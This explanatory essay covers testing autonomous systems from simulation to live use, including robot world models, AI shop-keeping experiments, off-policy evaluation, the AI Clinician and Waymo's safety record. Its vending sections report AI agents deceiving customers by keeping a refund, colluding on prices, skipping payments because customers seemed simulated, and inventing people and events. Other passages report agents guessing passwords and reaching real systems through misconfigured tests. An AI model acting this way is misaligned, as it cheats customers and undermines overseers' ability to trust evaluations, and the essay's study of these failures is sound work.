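A generated video can look convincing and still show something impossible, such as a cup staying in a grip that would slip. Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to mistakes in the generated video, which the robot then faithfully carries out. Cameras also cannot capture some relevant information. Mohan and colleagues attribute some of their system's trouble with holding objects to the lack of touch or force measurements, and *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), which presents another world model for robots, suggests that touch sensors may be necessary.

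Searching many actions also leads to the optimizer's curse, because each of V-JEPA 2's 8,000 candidates is another chance to select an action whose predicted result is too good. In a reaching test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but a movement of about 5 centimetres scored best. The direction was right, so the arm could cover the remaining distance in later steps. Replanning may not fix other errors, such as when a gripper closes too early and knocks the object over.

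Limiting the search reduces this risk. Assran and colleagues restrict the size of each movement because their model had little training data on large ones. Mohan and colleagues start the search from actions typical of the training data. Alrasheed and colleagues let a trained policy propose eight actions and use the world model only to choose among them, which raised success in simulation from 65 to 77 per cent. On seven tasks where the policy had room to improve, the learned model achieved 82 per cent of the gain from a perfect simulator. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero because the world model can't choose a good action if the policy doesn't propose one.

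### Genie 3 and the dispute over generated worlds

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. According to OpenCV's *genie 3*, objects stay where they were when the view changes, and a typed instruction can change the weather or add an animal. Google DeepMind had already presented the previous version, Genie 2, as a source of environments for training and evaluating agents. IBTimes UK's *Genie 3 Is Here* quotes a stronger claim from two of the company's researchers, Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter. They say agents could train in an unlimited variety of simulated environments, which makes world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks much as a person can.

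Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, also regards world models as a route to capable agents, but he and his colleagues argue against predicting pixels. They write that research on video-generating models has often focused on how realistic the predictions look, perhaps because planning with these models takes so much computation. Their comparison with Cosmos supports that explanation. DreamZero is evidence against their position, since it uses a video generator to control real robots about seven times a second. Ye and colleagues argue that improving a robot's abilities now depends mainly on improving the generated video.

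The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* gives a reason to use generated worlds more cautiously, for short-range comparisons instead of unsupervised training. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used one for such a comparison, testing eight versions of a robot policy in a video model and on real robots, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions correctly but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

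The two sides disagree most about whether skills learned in a generated world will work outside it. OpenCV describes an agent called SIMA pursuing goals inside Genie 3's worlds, which is not evidence of success on hardware. *WEAVER* comes closer to testing the claim, reporting a 38 per cent improvement in an existing robot policy's success rate without further real-world practice. But its world model is specialised for robot manipulation and the policy was already trained, so the result only weakly supports the idea that agents could acquire general physical skills in Genie 3. A more direct test would train one policy in Genie 3's worlds and another on real recordings, then compare them on a real robot.

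## Language-model agents between test environments and live systems

A language model produces only text, so it can act only if another program does what the text requests, such as running a simulation, answering a customer or ordering stock. The request can look the same whether that program operates a simulator or a real business. Developers can therefore move a language-model agent into a live environment with little work, and without learning much about how it will behave there.

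### The tool-call loop

Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, define an AI agent as a program that runs a language model in a loop. A developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. At the dam, one tool might read the gauge and another might set the gate to a given percentage. The loop has four steps:

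1. The program sends the model the task, the tool descriptions and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a request to set the gate to 40 per cent.
3. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the longer record to the model, which chooses again.

Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, point out that the model determines how many rounds the loop takes, unless the loop reaches a limit on time or text. The model's only information about the run is the record, so the program has to write the time of each reading into it. On long tasks the record can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so developers often drop the oldest parts and give the model tools for keeping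 notes.

The program around the model determines what each tool call can do. The dam's owner could remove the gate tool, require an operator's approval before it runs, or connect it to a simulated gate without changing the model.

### Agents that operate simulators

Many engineering agents have tools that work only on a simulator. Li and colleagues study agents that design power converters, the circuits that change electricity from one voltage or form to another. Normally an engineer builds a simulated converter, runs it, measures the result and revises the design. Here the agent does this work. It acts only between runs, every few minutes, while the converter's controller runs inside the simulation at much shorter time steps.

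In a study of 269 power-supply design tasks cited by Li and colleagues, feedback from the simulator raised the success rate from 14 to 46 per cent in one comparison and from 25 to 85 per cent in another. The finished designs are also easy to check, because another program can run them under conditions the agent never tried.

*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with the drug company AstraZeneca, that advises engineers about crystallisation. The system changes one setting in a simulated process, keeps the others fixed and compares the results. In one test, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. The language model GPT-4o, without the simulator, suggested cooling the mixture more slowly. The full system found that cooling by 5.25 degrees an hour gave larger crystals than cooling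 by 3 degrees an hour, and recommended cooling even faster.

The simulator's output reversed the advice, so the new advice is only as reliable as the simulator. The new advice also goes beyond the two cooling rates compared in the answer. Two senior specialists scored the system's answers for correctness based on their own experience, but their scores don't show what would happen to a real batch.

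Han and colleagues let an agent read, change or stop a soil simulation while it is running, and an engineer can work on it at the same time. The simulation represents soil as separate grains and calculates the forces at tens of thousands of contacts at every step, so a run can take hours or days. In one experiment, seven language models each had three attempts, without human help, to adjust a model of sand until it matched laboratory data. They reached the targets in 20 of the 21 attempts. "Live" in the paper's title means that the simulation is still running, and the agents did not control any real ground.

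These agents can act unsupervised inside a simulator, but outside it they only make recommendations. People decide whether to follow them, as they did with the routes that Claude planned for the Perseverance rover.

Evidence about agents with more authority is scarce, at least in transport. In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 groups of studies released between January 2023 and August 2026. They rated each system's capability separately from where its developers had tested it. Fourteen systems reached the highest capability level, meaning they used feedback from earlier actions to change later decisions. Thirteen of these had been tested only in simulation and one in a controlled real-world trial, and none was in routine use.

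Sabir and colleagues also found no substantial evidence about robustness and failure for any of the 42. They recommend leaving low-level control, hard limits and final authority to specialist systems or accountable people. Their selection does not cover the whole field, so they may have missed some trials, but it gives little support for putting such an agent in control of a real road network.

### A simulated vending business

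The testing company Andon Labs has put language models in charge of both simulated and real small shops, which allows a more direct comparison. *Vending-Bench*, by the company's founders (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), describes the simulated version. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for products with a search engine, orders them by email and sets the prices. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash.

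Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula simulates the customers by calculating daily sales from the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at $2, and the formula reduces sales by 2 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in price. At $2.20, the machine would sell eight cans a day.

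A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. The table shows some of the results from five runs of each model and one attempt by a person.

| | Average final worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
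| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs varied widely around their average. Only three made a profit, so those three must have ended with at least $3,360 on average. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It then announced that the business had closed. When the simulator kept charging $2 a day, the agent tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

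### A real shop in an office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. They called the agent Claudius. The programmer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers and goods were real, but part of the set-up was simulated. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling it.

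Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous items, but it lost money. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. Customers also talked it into discounts. When an employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

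From 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius wrote as if it were a person. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff when people questioned this. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

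Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, with newer models and additional shops in New York and London. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and collect money before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase, but it could set prices and make promises to customers without approval.

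Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell which change helped most. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. Futurism reports that the agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters persuaded it to give the PlayStation away.

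Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco with a budget of $100,000. An agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, and it hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) notes that the company employs those workers and guarantees their pay, so the agent's mistakes should not affect their wages.

### Four parts of the gap

Vending-Bench anticipated some of what happened in the office. It showed that a model could find suppliers and restock a machine but still fail over a longer period, and that a confused agent might start sending alarmed emails. It could not have shown that customers would talk the agent into discounts, because it simulated their purchases with a formula. The comparison is also loose, since the two experiments used different versions of Claude.

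Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, offer a way to sort such failures. They define the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. Unlike the performance gap used for robots, this gap is signed, and a positive value means the agent does worse in reality. They trace it to differences in four parts of a Markov decision process: observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Most of their evidence comes from benchmarks, but the real shops provide an example of each difference.

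An observation gap arises when the agent's inputs differ from those in its tests. For example, an agent given a city's name in Chinese might choose the right tool but enter the name in Chinese characters where the software accepts only English. In one benchmark, switching from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent for GPT-5, and from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. If the English test is the simulation and Chinese speakers are the real users, the gaps in success rate are 15 and 41 percentage points. At a real café in Stockholm, an agent ordered 120 eggs although anyone standing in the kitchen would have seen that there was no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

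Actions that seem valid in a test can be useless or forbidden outside it. For language-model agents, Liu and colleagues emphasise tools with overlapping functions or misleading names. Mishra (2026), a researcher at Amazon, describes a similar problem in the talk *From RL to IRL*. In an early training run, an agent filling in an expense form clicked a "Submit" button in an advertisement, then started entering personal details on another website. In Anthropic's shop, Claudius and its manager were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

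In a transition gap, an action or the passage of time has effects that the simulator left out. Real software may time out or return an incomplete response. Another of Mishra's training agents found that its login had expired, guessed at the password and locked the account. Restarting the simulation would undo the lockout, but a real user wouldn't have that option. Vending-Bench's customer formula doesn't include theft, but an employee told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. Claudius proposed sending the unknown thieves a demand for payment, then tried to hire the employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

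Agents also fail when the reward in training differs from what their owner wants. Many benchmarks count only correct answers, so an agent may learn to ignore fees and delays. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because its training to be helpful led it to treat customers like friends.

Liu and colleagues recommend remedies that robot engineers use, including domain randomization. Developers would train an agent with typing errors, several languages, duplicate tools, timeouts and hidden fees. This should help with common faults, but few developers would have thought to include a law about onions. As with the tokamak controllers, the training covers only what developers think to vary.

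### A harder simulation

Epoch AI describes a second version of Vending-Bench that draws on experience from real deployments. It runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Newer models make much more money in it, though its scores are not comparable with those from the first version. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports final balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2.

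Claude Opus 4.6 made some of its profit by agreeing to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then keeping the money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest between three models, in which the agents discussed a minimum price by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one and soon undercut it. Claudius, by contrast, gave too much to its customers, who were real people.

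The difference may come from newer models, different instructions or the absence of real people. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed an example that supports the last explanation. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. An evaluator can't tell from this whether the model would cheat a real customer. A more realistic simulator might reduce the problem. Andon Labs has also responded by running real businesses.

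### Why a few weeks of profit prove little

Real businesses have a drawback as tests because each has only one history, whereas a simulator can at least run the same year several times. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, and that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded.

The problem is especially clear in financial trading. A language model may have read about past prices during training, so a backtest could reward its memory of what happened. A trial with real money on future prices avoids this, but it takes a long time to show anything. Suppose a model trades with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 a year, which would be a good result, and its returns have a standard deviation of 40 per cent a year. Over a trial of t years,

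expected gain = 40% × t

standard deviation of the gain = 40% × √t

After four weeks, the expected gain is 3.1 per cent and the standard deviation is 11.1 per cent. If returns are normally distributed, this skilled trader would lose money in about 39 per cent of four-week trials, compared with 50 per cent for a trader with no skill. It would take four years for the expected gain to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

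Comparing several models also introduces the optimizer's curse. If six models with no skill each traded for four weeks, and their results were independent, the best of them would gain about 14 per cent on average. In practice, the models would all trade during the same weeks, so if prices rose, every model that happened to bet on a rise would look skilful. Adding more models would not provide data from another period.

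### When a simulated boundary is live

When an agent deals with real money and customers, the people in charge know that its mistakes will have consequences. In a test, they may not realise this. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached the systems of real organisations because the tests were misconfigured. The testers had believed that the environment was simulated.

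## Testing a system before it is given control

Engineers cannot observe how a system handles the consequences of its own actions until it acts, but letting it act before they know whether it is safe puts people at risk. They therefore test in stages, replacing simulated parts with real ones and giving the system control only late in the process.

### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
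|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous conditions | Effects the simulator leaves out |
| Software and hardware in the loop | Coding mistakes, missed deadlines, too little memory | Errors in the simulated environment |
| Replay of records | Trouble with real readings and odd events | Effects of the system's own actions |
| Shadow mode | Late or missing live data, disagreements with operators | Effects of the system's own actions |
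| Limited live trial | Effects of its actions in a small area | Rare failures, other conditions |
| Gradual widening | Less common failures, new conditions | Conditions it has yet to meet |

A crash in simulation harms no one, so engineers can look for dangerous mistakes there first. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulated traffic test of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the software crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so a car that relied on its own sensors might do worse. A result this bad is reason enough to keep the software off the road, but a good result would be weaker evidence for letting it drive, because it would depend on how closely the simulated traffic resembled real traffic.

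The next tests use the code and computers that will run the machine. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* defines three versions. In software-in-the-loop testing, the final program code runs inside the simulation. In processor-in-the-loop testing, that code runs on a separate circuit board connected to the simulation. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulated environment runs in real time on its own hardware, so it no longer waits for a slow controller. Timing matters because an ordinary desktop computer takes an unpredictable amount of time to calculate each action. None of these tests can show how the controller would handle a leaking reservoir if the reservoir model doesn't include leaks.

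In a replay, engineers run the new software on old recordings. They can repeat this as often as they like but may end up adjusting the software to suit those recordings. Shadow mode avoids this by using live data. The system receives every reading as it arrives and records what it would have done, while a person or an older controller remains in charge.

A system's actions first have real effects in a limited live trial. Engineers start with a small area or a short run, and someone is ready to take over, such as the safety driver in an early driverless car. If the trial goes well, they widen the permitted conditions step by step, much as flight-test crews do with a new aircraft.

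### What shadow mode misses

Suppose a planner runs in shadow mode at the dam for ten days, and each day it proposes releasing 1 million cubic metres less than the operator does. The log shows ten small disagreements. They stay small because each morning the planner starts from the water level that the operator's releases produced. If the planner had been in control and had kept proposing the same amounts, the reservoir would have ended up with 10 million cubic metres more water. The planner might have reacted to the rising water by releasing more, but the log can't show whether it would have, because the water never rose.

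The log also doesn't show how other people would have reacted to the system's actions. A self-driving system in shadow mode may record that it would have braked a second before the human driver did, but the driver behind never had to respond to that earlier braking.

A disagreement doesn't show which decision was right, so engineers can ask experts to judge each case, or use past records to estimate what would have happened under the new policy.

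### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Estimating how a new policy would perform from decisions made by someone else is known as off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance weighting, relies on cases in which the recorded decision-makers happened to do what the new policy would have done. These cases get extra weight to make up for the ones in which they did something else:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × sum of w(i) × G(i) over all n records

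w(i) = product of π(a|s) / b(a|s) over all steps in record i

G(i) is the outcome of record i, such as 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not. π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the original decision-makers would choose it.

This works well for a single decision. Suppose doctors gave 80 of 100 similar patients a low dose and 20 a high dose, and 15 of those 20 survived. A new policy would give everyone the high dose. Each high-dose record gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each low-dose record a weight of zero, so the estimated survival rate is 5 × 15/100, or 75 per cent.

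The method becomes unreliable over many steps. If the doctors chose the new policy's action half the time, the chance that a record matches the policy for 20 steps in a row is 0.5 to the power 20, or about one in a million, so a matching record gets a weight of about a million. With 10,000 records, there is a 99 per cent chance that none match, in which case the estimated survival rate is zero. If one survivor's record does match, the estimate is about 10,500 per cent. The average estimate over many such datasets would be right, but the estimate from any one of them is useless.

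Statisticians can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent, but a single matching patient could still determine the whole result. The estimates are less reliable the more a policy differs from current practice.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise it, but according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they still disagree about the right balance. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both.

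*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* summarises how the program works. The developers divided the records of 17,083 Boston intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour blocks. The program assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and the developers used reinforcement learning on the records to produce a recommended dose for each state. At one decision every four hours, 20 decisions cover little more than three days of treatment.

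The developers set aside a fifth of their data for validation. In those records, patients were significantly less likely to die when their doctors' doses had matched the program's. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, says this suggests that such dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the doctors may have departed from the recommended dose mainly for sicker patients. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in which the dose has no effect.

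| | Dose matched the program's | Dose did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill (10% die) | 480 patients, 48 deaths | 120 patients, 12 deaths |
| Severely ill (40% die) | 100 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 120 deaths |
| All | 580 patients, 15% die | 420 patients, 31% die |

Patients whose doses matched the program's recommendations die half as often, but only because more of them were mildly ill at the start. Comparing equally ill patients would correct for this if the records fully captured severity. But a doctor may respond to a patient's colour or confusion, which aren't in the program's data, and patients grouped into the same one of the 750 states may have very different chances of survival. Importance weighting has the same weakness because it treats all patients in a state as alike.

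Yu and Huang (2023) write in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that sepsis is too poorly understood for researchers to judge easily how good a treatment is, either while a program is learning or afterwards. Asking experts to mark the program's recommendations doesn't solve this problem. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a program meant to improve on current practice must sometimes disagree with doctors, who then have to tell a better idea from a harmful one.

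The program's developers have continued to test it. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed it against four hazards in sepsis treatment. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for what amounts to a shadow-mode study in four British intensive care units. Doctors choose the doses, and the researchers check whether the software runs reliably on live data.

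A follow-on study, *AI Clinician XP2*, planned to enrol 64 participants in 2023. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors say whether the recommended dose seems right and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. Their answers can show how often a supervising doctor would object, which is useful to know before giving the program more authority. But in both studies the doctors still decide the treatment, so neither can show whether patients would do better if the program set the doses. The registry entry for the second study dates from the day the study was due to start and lists its status as unknown.

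*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from June 2026, still calls for evaluation on new patients before anyone deploys such methods. Such tests are rare throughout intensive care. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 survey in which only 18 of 494 AI studies had followed patients forward in time.

Tests matter because a system already in use can perform poorly. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that a widely used sepsis alarm, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33 per cent of cases in an independent check, and 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Another alarm, TREWS, did better in a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters. Deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors responded within three hours than when they left the alarm unaddressed. But the doctors who responded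 may have had different patients from those who didn't, so a trial that assigned the alarm at random would provide stronger evidence.

### How many clean trials are enough

Live trials show real consequences, but a short series of successes says little about rare failures. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

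(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the test needs about 47,000 trials.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of later use, and that nobody changes the system between testing and use. Thirty thousand runs of one simulated storm would provide almost no evidence about other storms. If the trials take place in a simulator, the bound applies only to failures in that simulator.

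*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one.

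Proving that the cars are better takes much longer. If H is the human rate of deaths per mile and λ the cars' true rate, then

miles needed = λ × (2.487 / (H − λ))²

The figure 2.487 combines 95 per cent confidence with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Showing that they are 5 per cent safer would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and that pilot schemes and rules that change with the evidence might be essential.

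*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so it would be better to ask how much the miles add to the confidence they already have. This is a fair point, but developers must then justify that earlier confidence, which comes partly from simulations.

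### Waymo's move to driverless service

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project in 2009, went through most of these stages. Kalra and Paddock report that by 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator at the wheel, and had been in 11 crashes. When an operator took over, engineers could later work out what the car would have done.

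Waymo also uses simulation to replay human crashes. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted.

The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It tests each new software version against set criteria before release and presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Crash statistics then serve as a check on that judgment.

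By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the national rate from 2013, about three people would have died in crashes over that distance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage still too low for a statistically significant result, so the comparison with human drivers uses less severe crashes.

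The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in 2025 and covering 56.7 million miles. The company's researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. They calculated human crash rates from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, leaving out motorways. They then made three adjustments:

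- They counted crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Using the first figure for people and the second for Waymo would make Waymo look twice as bad.
- They gave more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
- They raised the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

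The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all its driverless miles up to June 2026, though no journal has reviewed the updated figures in the table.

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
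| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

An outside study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this count, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

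### Objections to the comparison

Crash records for human drivers and driverless cars differ, so any comparison depends on how researchers reconcile them. IIHS found that driverless cars had 35 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the difference between the cities may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

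Waymo's own injury figures show the opposite order, with a rate 90 per cent lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix. Its cars have similar injury rates in the two cities, 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. The difference between the two reductions is therefore due more to the human rates than to Waymo's cars.

Another objection is that many driverless cars carry nobody who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44 per cent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap.

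Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not anyone is on board, show a similar reduction. The airbag figures are a strong answer. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate by the ratio of 44 to 28 would still leave it about 72 per cent below the human rate.

Streetsblog USA makes a different complaint in its headline, that human drivers are too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Researchers can't easily compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. However, Kalra and Paddock report that 41 per cent of US fatal crashes involve alcohol. Removing the same share of injury crashes from the human figures would still leave Waymo's injury rate about 70 per cent lower.

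*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to analyse insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

Some critics suspect that driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. Waymo's rear-end injury crashes have fallen by only 48 per cent, less than any other type it lists. Jang found that driverless cars hit the car in front only about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Sudden braking would also lower that ratio. Jang checked whether an unusual number of driverless cars were already stopped when hit, which would be a sign of sudden braking,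 and didn't find this in rear-end crashes. But that check doesn't rule out hard braking by cars that were still moving when hit.

The results also apply only to the conditions in which Waymo has driven. The cities in the comparison get almost no snow, and the human mileage data don't allow an adjustment for time of day. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors.

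Finally, the averages combine many versions of Waymo's software, and a new version could be worse than the last. Suppose the fleet drives 3 million miles a week. A version that doubled the injury rate would cause about four injury crashes a week instead of two, which Waymo could detect within a month or two. But at the present rate, a crash with a serious injury happens only about once in 30 weeks, so a version that doubled that rate could be in use for years before Waymo could detect the increase.

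## Automatic insulin dosing, from simulated patients to daily use

Automatic insulin dosing went through much the same stages of testing as driverless cars, but researchers could measure its effects in randomized trials, which assign people by chance to the new system or the old treatment. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. People with the disease must take insulin for life, and most used to work out every dose themselves. An artificial pancreas takes over part of this work, using a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the pump every few minutes.

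### Late readings and slow insulin

The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). High glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, while low glucose, or hypoglycaemia, can quickly cause unconsciousness and even death. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, gives a formula that puts both dangers on one scale:

risk = 10 × (1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381))²

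G is glucose in mg/dL. The risk is zero at 112.5 and between 22 and 23 at both 50 and 250, so a reading 20 mg/dL below the target range counts as much as one 70 mg/dL above it.

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which in most studies lags blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes. Even rapid-acting insulin takes 10 to 15 minutes to start working and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). If a meal raises glucose by 3 mg/dL a minute, a 10-minute sensor lag and a 15-minute insulin delay mean that glucose rises by 75 mg/dL before the controller's response has any effect.

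The pump also can't take insulin back. Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL over several hours. At 210 mg/dL, two units would bring it down to 110. After half an hour, the reading may have barely moved. A controller that ignored the insulin that hasn't acted yet might then give another unit, which would eventually take glucose down to 60. By then the pump can only stop delivering insulin, and the person has to eat or drink something sugary.

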